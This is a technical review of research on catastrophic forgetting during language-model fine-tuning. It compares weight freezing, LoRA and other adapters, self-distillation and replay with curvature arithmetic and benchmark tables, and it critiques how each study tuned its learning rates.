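In a hypothetical model, four weights start at values that minimize the old-task loss. That loss has curvature 8 along the first weight, 4 along the second and 1 along each of the other two, and the weights don't interact. The new-task loss has gradient 1 for every weight, so decreasing any weight by $d$ lowers it by $d$. The same change raises the old-task loss by half the curvature along that weight times $d^2$.

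| Update | Gain on the new task | Damage to the old task |
|---|---|---|
| All four weights by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| A random two by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.035 on average |
| All four weights by 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0175 |
| A random two by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.14 on average |
| The two low-curvature weights by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Each weight in inverse proportion to its curvature | 0.4 | 0.034 |

Freezing two of the four weights at random and moving the others by the usual 0.1 halves the damage on average, but it also halves the gain. A full update with half the step reaches the same gain with only half that damage. To match the full update's gain of 0.4, the two trainable weights have to move twice as far. The damage then ranges from 0.04 to 0.24 across the six possible pairs, and five of the six do more damage than the full update.

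Updating only the two low-curvature weights cuts the damage from 0.07 to 0.04. In this model, choosing which weights to freeze by their curvature therefore protects old abilities, while freezing weights at random increases the damage. The update in the last row does slightly better without freezing anything. It moves the steep weights a little and the flat ones a lot, which a mask can only roughly approximate.

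The result for random freezing holds more generally. Let a full update do damage $\tfrac12(D+O)$, where $D$ comes from each weight's own curvature and $O$ from interactions between weights. Suppose each weight trains with probability $p$ and the trained ones move $1/p$ times as far, which keeps the expected gain the same. Each term in $D$ survives with probability $p$ and each term in $O$ with probability $p^2$, and the longer moves multiply both by $1/p^2$. The expected damage is

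$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{D}{p}+O\right)$$

Training half the weights doubles $D$ and leaves $O$ unchanged. Since $D$ can't be negative at a minimum of the loss, random freezing can't do better than full updates on average. But if the update lines up with steep directions spread over many weights, $O$ will be far larger than $D$, and the two methods will perform almost equally.

### What real networks add

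The example assumes that every weight change improves the score on the new task. In real training that score has a maximum, and the weights can keep changing after a run reaches it. Suppose the four-weight model needs a gain of only 0.2 for a perfect score. Moving all four weights by 0.1 overshoots and does 0.07 of damage, while moving a random two by 0.1 reaches the same score with half the damage. This may be why random masks beat freezing attention alone in Aguilar's tests, where recall of the new facts was about 99% under every policy. A lower learning rate also helped in those tests, as it would in the example.

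Improvement on the training data also differs from improvement on unseen questions. If a full update overfits, a restricted one could reach the same test score with less movement, which would be a real advantage. However, the restricted weights have to move further to get the same gain on the training data, and the quadratic formula becomes less accurate for large moves.

*Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) extends the theory to limited data. The model is linear and learns two tasks in turn, with weights $u$ for features the tasks share and weights $q$ for features specific to each task. One method freezes $u$ and trains only $q$ on the second task, and the other trains all the weights. When $q$ has more weights than the second task has examples, both methods fit those examples exactly. He, Bai and Yang derive the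 expected forgetting for each method and conclude that freezing causes less forgetting when the two tasks are close together in parameter space.

Their inequality asks for more than closeness. If the two tasks are identical and the data has no noise, it reduces to

$$\left(\frac{p_2}{p}+\frac{p_2\,(p+p_2)}{p\,(p_2-n-1)}\right)\|u\|^2<\|q\|^2$$

where $p$ is the number of frozen weights, $p_2$ the number of trainable ones and $n$ the number of new examples. With 900 frozen weights, 100 trainable ones and 20 examples, the bracket is about 1.5. The 100 trainable weights must then account for more of the true solution, by squared size, than the 900 frozen ones do. The frozen weights carry leftover errors from the first task, and the trainable ones have to absorb them. So the theory does give freezing a case, but only with a favourable split between frozen and trainable weights.

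### Forgetting that follows new facts

Kaplan and colleagues also ran their module-freezing experiment on smaller parts of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, training one part at a time on the same mix of known and unknown questions.

| Part that trained | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrices | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Value matrices | 0.5% | 90.1% |
| Output matrices | 0.6% | 92.5% |
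| Key matrices | 0.6% | 92.7% |
| All attention matrices | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Down matrices | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Gate and up matrices | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Forgetting rose almost linearly with learning. On a straight line from the attention row to the last row, each extra point of new facts comes with a loss of 0.16 points of old ones. That line predicts 91.9% for the down matrices and 89.4% for the gate and up matrices, both close to the measured values. The researchers conclude that freezing reduces forgetting only by reducing how many new facts the model learns, whichever part is frozen.

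The relation between learning and forgetting is less regular than the researchers claim. The runs that trained only query or value matrices learned almost nothing, yet kept fewer old facts than the run that trained down matrices. They also did worst on the questions the model already knew, so they may not have learned the answer format properly. In an appendix, the researchers write that training the whole attention block wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, which contradicts the table.

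Only one pair of runs in this experiment reached similar, useful levels of learning. Training all the feed-forward matrices gave nearly the same result as full fine-tuning, so freezing attention didn't help. No run had a learning score between 24% and 94%. The experiment is good evidence that a freeze shouldn't be credited with protecting old abilities when it blocks new learning. It doesn't rule out that a mask chosen weight by weight could let the model learn the facts with less loss of old abilities.

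### Self-distillation at equal learning

Kaplan and colleagues wanted a method that could learn the facts and keep the old ones. Theirs, self-distillation, restricts the model's outputs and leaves all of its weights free to move. They first train for one pass on questions the model can already answer, which teaches the format. They freeze a copy of that model as the teacher and then train on all the questions with the loss

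$$L=L_{task}+\lambda\,KL(p_{teacher}\,\|\,p_{model})$$

The second term penalises the model for shifting its predicted probabilities away from the teacher's at each token of the training examples. Marek and colleagues used a similar penalty on replayed text, but this version needs no text beyond the new dataset. The teacher must already be trained on the format. Using a copy made before any fine-tuning as the teacher slowed the learning of new facts and protected the old ones least.

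They compared this with several ways of restricting the weights, in the same experiment:

| Method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on distance from a snapshot | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Penalty weighted by Fisher scores | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| The same, much stronger | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

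All but one of these methods learned about the same amount, so the last column is a fair measure of protection. The Fisher penalty and LoRA prevented about a third of full fine-tuning's drop from its peak of 93%. Strengthening the Fisher penalty mostly slowed learning. Self-distillation avoided most of the loss, and worked about as well on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Every method ran at the same learning rate, 0.00005, which the researchers chose by looking at both learning and forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so its figure is less certain.

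The pattern also held for ordinary instruction data. After training on Alpaca with self-distillation, the model still got 85.2% of the old facts right, 5.7 points more than after full fine-tuning, and its AlpacaEval score was about the same.

Kaplan and colleagues then asked why a penalty on outputs works better than one on weights. They taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model learned every new fact with both kinds of name. With a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names and by about 4 after training on the codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance to real names, the drop grew steadily with resemblance, from 2.1 to 10.3 points. Even with the same method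 and equal learning, then, the amount of forgetting depends on the content of the new data.

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that pairs a vector for each subject, its key, with a direction for the answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score for "Greece" on any other subject in proportion to the overlap between the two keys:

$$\text{change for Milan}=\text{change for Bergadena}\times\langle k_{Bergadena},k_{Milan}\rangle$$

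for keys of length 1. If the score for Bergadena rises by 5 and the overlap is 0.8, the score for Milan rises by 4, which may be enough to displace Italy. With an overlap of 0.1, it rises by 0.5. A cap on the size of the weight change takes no account of this overlap, while the output penalty acts directly on the competing answers. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens didn't work at all.

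### LoRA and selective freezing on exam questions

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* found less protection from LoRA than Kaplan and colleagues did. The paper tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from four benchmarks, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and counted how many of the questions it had first answered correctly it then got wrong. The paper compared full fine-tuning with a LoRA run that had learned about as many answers.

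| Questions | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exams | 168 | 168 | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| Medical exams | 191 | 193 | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| School science | 104 | 104 | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| Common sense | 86 | 86 | 19.8% | 19.9% |

Over all four sets, full fine-tuning lost 703 old answers and LoRA lost 705. At matched learning, the adapter protected nothing.

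However, the comparison used poor settings for both methods. Both used plain gradient descent, and after 25 passes the full run had learned only 27% of the medical questions. With AdamW, full fine-tuning learned 99.9% of them and forgot 30.6% of the old ones, so it learned nearly four times as much and forgot less. The team didn't test LoRA with AdamW, and tried only one LoRA setting, rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices, which are a bad place to store facts according to both Kaplan and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab. The result shows that LoRA doesn't always forget less, but it is weak evidence about well-tuned LoRA.

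The same study has a better test of selective freezing. For one small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on old questions changes by about

$$\Delta L_{old}\approx-\eta\sum_j g^{old}_j\,g^{new}_j$$

where $g^{old}_j$ and $g^{new}_j$ are the gradients for weight $j$ on the old and new questions. A weight does harm when its two gradients have opposite signs, and the method freezes all such weights. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they made up 50% to 58% of the total, so the method freezes about as much as HFT does, but it chooses by sign.

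When the team computed the signs from the very questions used to measure forgetting, the model forgot none of them, which isn't surprising. The more informative test used half of the old questions to compute the signs and the other half to measure forgetting:

| Questions | Learned: full / replay / selective freezing | Forgotten: full / replay / selective freezing |
|---|---|---|
| General exams | 178 / 157 / 179 | 26.0% / 14.4% / 10.9% |
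| Medical exams | 208 / 124 / 243 | 50.4% / 20.4% / 11.6% |
| School science | 104 / 86 / 116 | 10.4% / 3.0% / 1.9% |
| Common sense | 86 / 70 / 147 | 22.8% / 6.8% / 4.4% |

With selective freezing, the model learned at least as much as with full fine-tuning on every set and forgot 58% to 82% less. This agrees with the four-weight example, in which updating a well-chosen half of the weights works better than updating all of them. However, the result came from plain gradient descent on a small model, and the old questions used to choose the weights came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. A set of unrelated abilities would be a harder test.

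### Two rankings of the adapters

Restrictions differ from one another as well as from full fine-tuning, and two studies from 2026 rank the adapter methods differently. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, favour orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT). Where LoRA adds a low-rank matrix, OFT multiplies the pretrained matrix by a trained rotation, built from small blocks whose size sets the number of parameters. The rotation leaves the matrix's singular values unchanged, and the researchers suspected that this preserves old abilities. They trained two models on maths and medical reasoning and averaged three tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning to measure retention. These are the changes in points for Qwen2.5-7B:

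| Method | Maths | General, after maths | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 | +7.3 | −12.6 |
| OFT, block 32 | +11.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.6 |
| OFT, block 64 | +10.9 | −11.0 | +3.1 | −7.9 |
| OFT, block 128 | +12.5 | −10.0 | +6.0 | −10.1 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +9.6 | −12.1 | +1.5 | −12.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +10.1 | −8.8 | +3.1 | −11.5 |

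OFT with block 64 and LoRA at rank 32 both gained 3.1 points in medicine, but OFT lost 3.6 fewer points of general ability. In maths, their gains were again about equal, but OFT lost 2.2 more points. In both subjects, LoRA at rank 16 learned much less than full fine-tuning and lost nearly as much general ability, so on this evidence it offered no protection.

OFT's headline result is a loss of only 2.6 points after training on maths, with block size 32, but the next size up lost 11.0. Such a large jump between neighbouring sizes suggests noise, and Huang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reports that they also used one learning rate for all the methods. Results for the other model, Llama 3.2 3B, suggest that this rate didn't suit every method. Every LoRA run on that model scored lower on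 maths after training on maths than before, and PiSSA, a variant that starts from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, fell from 27.8% to 0.7%.

Li and colleagues compared six adapter methods on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and an image generator, with roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and trained with three random seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia documents for the language models, and as the change in unrelated images for the image generator. Of the 12 settings, eight involved language and four involved images. LoRA forgot least in nine of them, and OFT, MiLoRA and HRA (which, like OFT, is built from orthogonal transformations) each did so in one. When the researchers chose the learning rate on two seeds and measured forgetting on the third, LoRA still forgot least in eight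 of the 12.

Using the same learning rate for every method can distort a ranking, because the best rate varies widely between methods. For maths on Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.00003 for the largest PiSSA adapter to 0.001 for HRA, a factor of 33. The two studies also measured different things. A small rise in loss on Wikipedia text may not mean a small decline in the ability to follow instructions, which makes up part of the *PEFT-Arena* average.

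Li and colleagues didn't match learning either, since they gave each method the rate that did best on the new task. After training on code, Llama 3.1 8B looked like this:

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6% | 55.6% | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8% | 54.1% | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.0% | 54.4% | 0.025 |
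| PiSSA | 40.5% | 53.9% | 0.043 |

PiSSA forgot the most and scored highest on one of the two coding tests, so LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. But LoRA beat PiSSA on the other coding test, which doesn't fit that explanation.

Choosing learning rates by task score alone can also hide large differences in forgetting. On Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA scored best with a rate of 0.001 at rank 7 and 0.00001 at rank 14. The two models scored almost the same on GSM8K (83.1% and 83.2%), but the rank-7 model forgot twelve times as much. It forgot more than any other method of its size, while the rank-14 model forgot the least of its size. When many settings learn equally well, the task score does little to narrow the choice of learning rate, which largely determines how much the model forgets. A search that also measured retention would have avoided this problem.

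The study weakens the explanation for OFT's advantage. LoRA also barely changes the singular values, although its method doesn't require them to stay the same. When Li and colleagues reset the singular values of trained models to their original sizes and kept the other changes from training, task scores changed by no more than about a point.

Forgetting did depend on which directions had changed. For all six methods, resetting roughly the strongest third of each matrix's singular directions to their pretrained state reduced forgetting more than resetting the middle or weakest third. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reset removed about four fifths of LoRA's forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by one point. On Llama 3.1 8B, it removed about half and lowered accuracy by 27 points. So some of LoRA's changes to a model can be purely harmful while others carry the new skill, and the proportions depend on the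 model.

Neither study settles whether adapters beat full fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues ran it only once, at a single learning rate. Huang and colleagues did find that the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning nearly vanished under reinforcement learning. In that setting, full fine-tuning, OFT and LoRA all gained between 11.6 and 12.6 points for Qwen on maths, and general ability rose slightly with all three.

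### How rarely papers document their tuning

Li and colleagues also reviewed the papers behind the methods in Hugging Face's adapter library, a widely used software package. Of the 64 papers that compared trained methods, 7 documented testing at least three learning rates for each method and choosing between them on a separate validation set. Nine documented repeated training runs with an estimate of the variation, and 25 documented comparable data, training length, adapted modules and parameter counts. No comparison met all of these standards and also published its learning-rate ranges.

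Most of the remaining papers were unclear, so some teams may have tuned carefully without reporting it. The review also relied on AI-assisted reading, and a library's contents aren't a representative sample of research. But an earlier survey with a different sample found a similar pattern, with 46 of 64 studies using a fixed learning rate.

### Applying the test to earlier claims

A fair comparison has to search learning rates for both restricted and unrestricted training, measuring old abilities throughout. It should then compare forgetting where both methods reach the same score on unseen examples of the new task, below that test's ceiling. Scores at the end of training are unreliable for this comparison because Huang and colleagues found that final checkpoints often overshoot. They got a better balance by moving the weights part of the way back towards the base model. The old abilities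 measured must also differ from those used to choose a mask, and the difference in forgetting between methods must exceed the variation between repeated runs.

| Claim | Learning matched? | Learning rates searched? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer beats LoRA (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, along whole frontiers | Yes, for both |
| Masks chosen by importance beat random masks (Yamaguchi and colleagues, Aguilar) | Yes | Several rates in Aguilar's tests only |
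| HFT beats full fine-tuning (Hui and colleagues) | HFT often learned more | One extra rate, on one model |
| LoRA beats full fine-tuning on code instructions (Biderman and colleagues) | Yes, at rank 256 | Yes, but for learning only |
| LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning (*Collaborative Parameter Learning*) | Yes | No |
| Self-distillation beats full fine-tuning (Kaplan and colleagues) | Nearly | For full fine-tuning, counting retention |
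| OFT beats LoRA (Huang and colleagues) | For some pairs | No |
| LoRA forgets least of six adapters (Li and colleagues) | Roughly | Yes, but for learning only |

The first claim comes closest to passing, although only on older models. Self-distillation also does well, since the method it was compared with used a learning rate chosen with forgetting in mind. The advantage of chosen masks over random ones is fairly secure too, because the masks in each comparison leave similar numbers of weights trainable, so a badly set learning rate is less likely to favour one of them.

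The claim that updating a random half of the weights beats a full update is unsupported because the full update was not properly tuned. Based on the four-weight arithmetic, a well-tuned full update should do at least as well. If HFT still did better after a proper hyperparameter search, the likely reason would be something the arithmetic leaves out, such as less overfitting.

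## What happens over repeated rounds

Most of the comparisons so far covered a single round of fine-tuning. A model in use often goes through several, and each one can damage its original abilities and what it learned in earlier rounds. How much it retains depends on what the developer does with the mask or the adapter between rounds.

### Policies for a sequence

The table shows what eight rounds would do to a model under different policies.

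| Policy | Original weights still unchanged after eight rounds | What protects the learning from round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | Nothing |
| A fresh random half each round (HFT) | About 1 in 256 | Round 2 skips half of the matrices that round 1 trained |
| The same random half every round | 1 in 2 | Nothing, because later rounds retrain the same weights |
| A different eighth each round | None by the end | Later rounds never touch those weights |
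| One adapter trained on and on | All | Nothing |
| A new adapter each round, merged afterwards | Almost none | Later adapters add to it but don't retrain it |
| A separate adapter per task | All | The adapter stays frozen |

The HFT figure given earlier means that, on average, fewer than one of the 224 matrices in Llama 2 7B's layers would remain unchanged. HFT therefore always preserves half of the model from before the latest round, but does little to protect the original model. Using the same mask in every round permanently preserves half of the original weights, but all the new tasks then compete for the other half.

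Giving each round its own slice of the weights avoids both problems, but the developer has to know the number of rounds in advance, and each task gets only an eighth of the capacity. The frozen slices are still exposed to input drift. Separate adapters avoid that drift but need a router.

Hui and colleagues measured how far each part of Llama 2 Chat 7B had moved after eight rounds of HFT. The distance grew in proportion to the number of rounds a matrix had trained in, and matrices trained in all eight moved about as far as under full fine-tuning. If successive rounds pushed the weights in unrelated directions, four rounds would move a matrix only twice as far as one round. The proportional growth suggests that the rounds push partly in the same direction.

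Suppose, then, that every round would move a given matrix by the same amount. Full fine-tuning moves it eight steps, and HFT moves it $k$ steps, where $k$ averages 4. In the curvature formula, the damage from interactions between different matrices falls to a quarter. The damage from each matrix alone is multiplied by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{k}{8}\right)^2\right]=\tfrac14+\tfrac1{32}\approx0.28$$

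After a single round, that factor would be a half. Redrawing the mask averages out the random variation between draws, so over many rounds HFT resembles a full update with half the step size. A full update with a lower learning rate is therefore the natural control for HFT, but Hui and colleagues ran these eight rounds at one fixed rate, 0.00001.

### Half fine-tuning on eight tasks

The *TRACE* sequence has eight tasks, each with 5,000 training examples. In order, they are Chinese stance detection, labelling statements from the US central bank's rate-setting committee (FOMC) as hawkish or dovish, meeting summaries, Python completion, school science, two sets of arithmetic questions, and German news simplification. Hui and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat on the whole sequence. As before, OP is the average final score, and a negative BWT means forgetting.

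| Method | OP, 7B | BWT, 7B | OP, 13B | BWT, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 45.7 | −10.2 | 49.0 | −9.4 |
| HFT | 51.3 | −5.6 | 52.0 | −8.5 |
| Full, with GEM | 48.2 | −7.9 | 50.4 | −8.9 |
| HFT, with GEM | 50.2 | −5.9 | 53.6 | −6.1 |
| Full, with replay | 54.3 | +1.4 | 54.7 | −0.6 |
| HFT, with replay | 54.1 | +2.1 | 57.4 | +1.6 |
| One LoRA adapter | 6.4 | −45.2 | 26.5 | −30.0 |

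GEM stores examples from earlier tasks and adjusts any update that would raise the loss on them. Replay adds a tenth of the earlier data and some general instruction data to each round.

Subtracting BWT from OP gives the average score on each task just after the model learned it. At 7B this was 55.9 with full fine-tuning and 56.9 with HFT, so the models learned the tasks about equally well, and HFT's lead comes mainly from less forgetting. Two tasks, FOMC and school science, account for more than four fifths of that lead. At 13B the scores just after learning were 58.4 and 60.5, so better learning accounts for about two thirds of HFT's three-point lead, and the amount of forgetting was almost the same.

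Full fine-tuning with replay beat HFT without replay at both sizes. Adding HFT to replay made no difference at 7B but gained 2.7 points at 13B. A developer who can keep old examples will probably gain more from replaying them than from freezing weights.

How the half was chosen mattered more here than in the single-round tests. Hui and colleagues' usual rule, which chooses matrices by category within every layer, gave the 51.3 in the table. Freezing alternate layers in full gave an OP of 47.9 and a BWT of −8.3, and choosing matrices from anywhere in the model gave 46.9 and −9.2. Hui and colleagues attribute the usual rule's lead to its finer mixing of trained and frozen matrices. Each figure comes from one run, and the two published scores for full fine-tuning differ by 3 points. The usual rule's lead is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between the other two is too small to rank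 them.

### Forgetting that comes and goes

Much of the forgetting in this benchmark is temporary. When the fully fine-tuned 7B model learned school science in round 5, its FOMC score fell from 46.4 to 0.4. The score recovered to 43.1 after the model trained on arithmetic in round 6, although it had seen no FOMC examples in between.

The scoring rules may explain this. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, an FOMC answer counts only if it matches the reference string exactly, while a science answer counts if its first character is right. The science answers in the training data include an explanation. A model just trained on them probably adds an explanation to its FOMC labels too, and then scores zero even when the label is correct. The arithmetic answers are bare numbers, so training on them makes the model's answers short again.

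Hui and colleagues' detailed results show that the dip deepened as they trained more of the model:

| Share of layer weights trained | FOMC before the science round | Just after it | One round later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.9% | 65.3 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| 50.0% (HFT) | 59.1 | 46.0 | 66.5 |
| 61.1% | 65.7 | 6.3 | 68.3 |
| 100% (full fine-tuning) | 46.4 | 0.4 | 43.1 |
| One LoRA adapter | 52.6 | 0.0 | 48.4 |

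Freezing seems to stop a single round from replacing how the model answers. But the final OPs for the three partial shares were close (49.6, 51.3 and 49.9), and their BWTs were all −5.6. When Hui and colleagues also froze the embeddings and the output head, the FOMC score didn't drop, and BWT improved to −2.2. But that model reached only 58.1 when trained on school science, against 87.4 with ordinary HFT, and its OP was 46.1.

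A score taken after the last round also depends on which task comes last. After round 7, LoRA's average was 30.7, compared with 43.9 for full fine-tuning and 53.8 for HFT. The last round, in German, then cut LoRA's average to 6.4. Its scores on science and both arithmetic tasks fell to zero, and its Python completion score fell from 45.2 to 0.4. The Python score measures how similar the output is to the correct line of code, so even a wrong line would usually score higher than 0.4. The model had probably stopped writing code altogether.

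The sizes of the data and the adapter don't support Hui and colleagues' suggestion that LoRA forgot so much because adapters have little capacity for knowledge. Five thousand FOMC labels contain at most about 10,000 bits, while a rank-8 adapter on only the query and value matrices has 4.2 million parameters, which could hold around 8 million bits. Limited capacity also can't explain why the FOMC score recovered after round 6.

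### How well tuned the LoRA baseline was

The benchmark's LoRA baseline used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, which is close to the usual ratio. It also got more training, with 40 passes in total over the eight datasets, compared with 28 for full fine-tuning. These settings were reasonable, but nobody had tuned them. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026) plotted learning against forgetting on the same tasks, trying three learning rates for full fine-tuning but varying only the rank for LoRA.

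Hui and colleagues trained full fine-tuning on the longer schedule of 40 passes, and it scored lower than the 48.7 reported in the original paper. HFT leads their full fine-tuning result by 5.6 points and the original one by 2.6. HFT might also have done better with fewer passes, so the true gap is uncertain.

The designers ran both methods on five chat models, and LoRA's results varied widely:

| Model | Full: OP | Full: BWT | LoRA: OP | LoRA: BWT |
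|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 48.7 | −8.3 | 12.7 | −45.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 49.9 | −7.0 | 28.0 | −36.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 49.2 | −8.4 | 33.4 | −23.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 51.7 | −5.9 | 31.6 | −28.4 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 43.4 | −15.4 | 43.8 | −9.0 |

On Baichuan 2, LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning and gave slightly better final results. Vicuna 7B is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, yet LoRA caused about half as much forgetting on it as on Llama 2 Chat 7B under the same settings. Repeatedly training the same adapter is clearly risky, but the results of 6.4 and 12.7 on Llama 2 Chat 7B are extreme cases.

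### What remains of the first model

TRACE scores cover only the new tasks. Hui and colleagues also ran the nine tests they used for single rounds on the final 7B models. The averages below are calculated from the separate test scores.

| Model | General ability | Factual knowledge | School maths alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, before any round | 37.6 | 5.7 | 26.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 24.2 | 16.0 | 3.0 |
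| HFT | 27.2 | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| One LoRA adapter | 28.5 | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| Full, with replay | 29.2 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| HFT, with replay | 32.6 | 20.7 | 11.0 |

General ability fell 13.4 points over the eight rounds of full fine-tuning, and HFT reduced that drop by only about 3 points. This fits a method that protects the latest model rather than the original one. The reduction is much smaller than the arithmetic for a half-sized update would predict, but test scores need not follow the loss, and the weights may have moved too far for the curvature formula to work. The factual scores probably rose because most of the eight tasks trained the model to answer briefly, which helps on exact-match tests.

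LoRA did by far the worst on the new tasks but kept more general ability than HFT, except at 13B, where the two nearly tied (33.8 for LoRA and 33.9 for HFT, against 25.8 for full fine-tuning). LoRA also beat full fine-tuning on the benchmark's own tests of general ability for three of the five models. However, models trained with LoRA became much worse at following instructions. In the comparisons that Nayak and colleagues list, the model trained with one LoRA adapter lost to the original chat model on 94% of prompts, while the fully fine-tuned model lost on 53%.

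No method without replay kept more than half of the school maths score. The benchmark's designers attribute this to the two arithmetic tasks, whose training answers give only the final number, so the model learns to skip its working. Scores on a set of reasoning puzzles rose after the science round, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other rounds. The designers then had GPT-4 write reasoning into the training answers. With 500 of these examples per task, the model finished with an OP of 46.6, close to the 48.7 from 5,000 ordinary examples, and scored 12.7 points higher on school maths than after ordinary sequential training. Rewriting the answers preserved more school maths ability than freezing half the weights did.

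### A sequence in which LoRA forgot almost nothing

The strongest result in LoRA's favour comes from Ashish Pandey's *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, which trained BERT on four language-understanding tasks in turn. LoRA cut average forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6% on BERT, and from 24.2% to 1.7% on RoBERTa.

The final accuracies suggest that the adapter forgot little because it had learned little. Forgetting is averaged over the three earlier tasks, so adding three quarters of it to the final four-task average gives the average accuracy just after learning each task, which is about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. A model that always gave the most common answer on these four tests would also score about 60%. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, a fiftieth of the rate that O'Neill and colleagues found best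 for LoRA.

A longer sequence of tasks supports the same conclusion. When Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA's accuracy on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, fell by 35.8 to 37.5 points. About 68% of the validation pairs in MRPC do mean the same thing, so a model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would lose about 37 points. The adapter probably never learned to tell the pairs apart, and the new tasks just changed its default answer from yes to no.

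Pandey also tested one fixed mask, kept throughout the four tasks:

| What trained | Share of weights frozen | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Top two layers | 86.5% | 14.8% |
| Top layer | 93.0% | 13.2% |
| Top layer without its attention | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Classifier only | 99.5% | 3.1% |
| LoRA on all layers | 99.7% | 2.6% |

Forgetting drops sharply once about 95% of the weights are frozen, and Pandey concludes that LoRA helps mainly because it freezes nearly everything. The evidence fits that view, but the comparison includes only forgetting and not accuracy, so the models may have forgotten less because they learned less. The threshold doesn't seem to apply to large language models. HFT freezes only half of the layer weights and cut forgetting on the eight TRACE tasks by almost half at 7B.

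### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning over a sequence of tasks in which the adapter did learn. They trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks, merging the adapter into the model after each one and starting a new adapter for the next. Before testing on a task, they retrained its classification head, so the results don't depend on a lost answer format. The two methods were equally accurate on the first task, but LoRA's accuracy on earlier tasks then fell faster than full fine-tuning's at every rank, and fastest at low ranks.

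Their explanation relies on the singular value decomposition, this time of the weight matrix itself. Each of its rank-1 pieces has a direction, its singular vector, and a size, its singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to the large pieces that already exist. LoRA often adds large new pieces that resemble none of the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. A singular vector $y$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

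$$\max_i\;\cos(y,x_i)<\epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. A vector can fail to resemble any of the old ones even when together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread equally over all the old directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

The team counted intruders among the ten largest pieces of each matrix. In the Llama 2 7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and maths, the team found intruders with LoRA at ranks up to 256. The rank 2,048 model trained on maths had none, and fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, as did keeping LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ at 8 instead of raising it with the rank.

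Models with more intruders had forgotten more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 across a sweep of learning rates on RoBERTa and 0.59 on the Llama models. Neither RoBERTa nor the Llama models showed a significant link between intruders and accuracy on the new task.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers took the largest one in each matrix and changed its size:

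$$W=W_0+\Delta W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the intruder's output and input directions, and $\sigma_i$ is its singular value. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. On Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on maths at rank 256, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. On RoBERTa trained to recognise duplicate questions, setting it to 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2% and left accuracy the same. Values above 1 increased forgetting.

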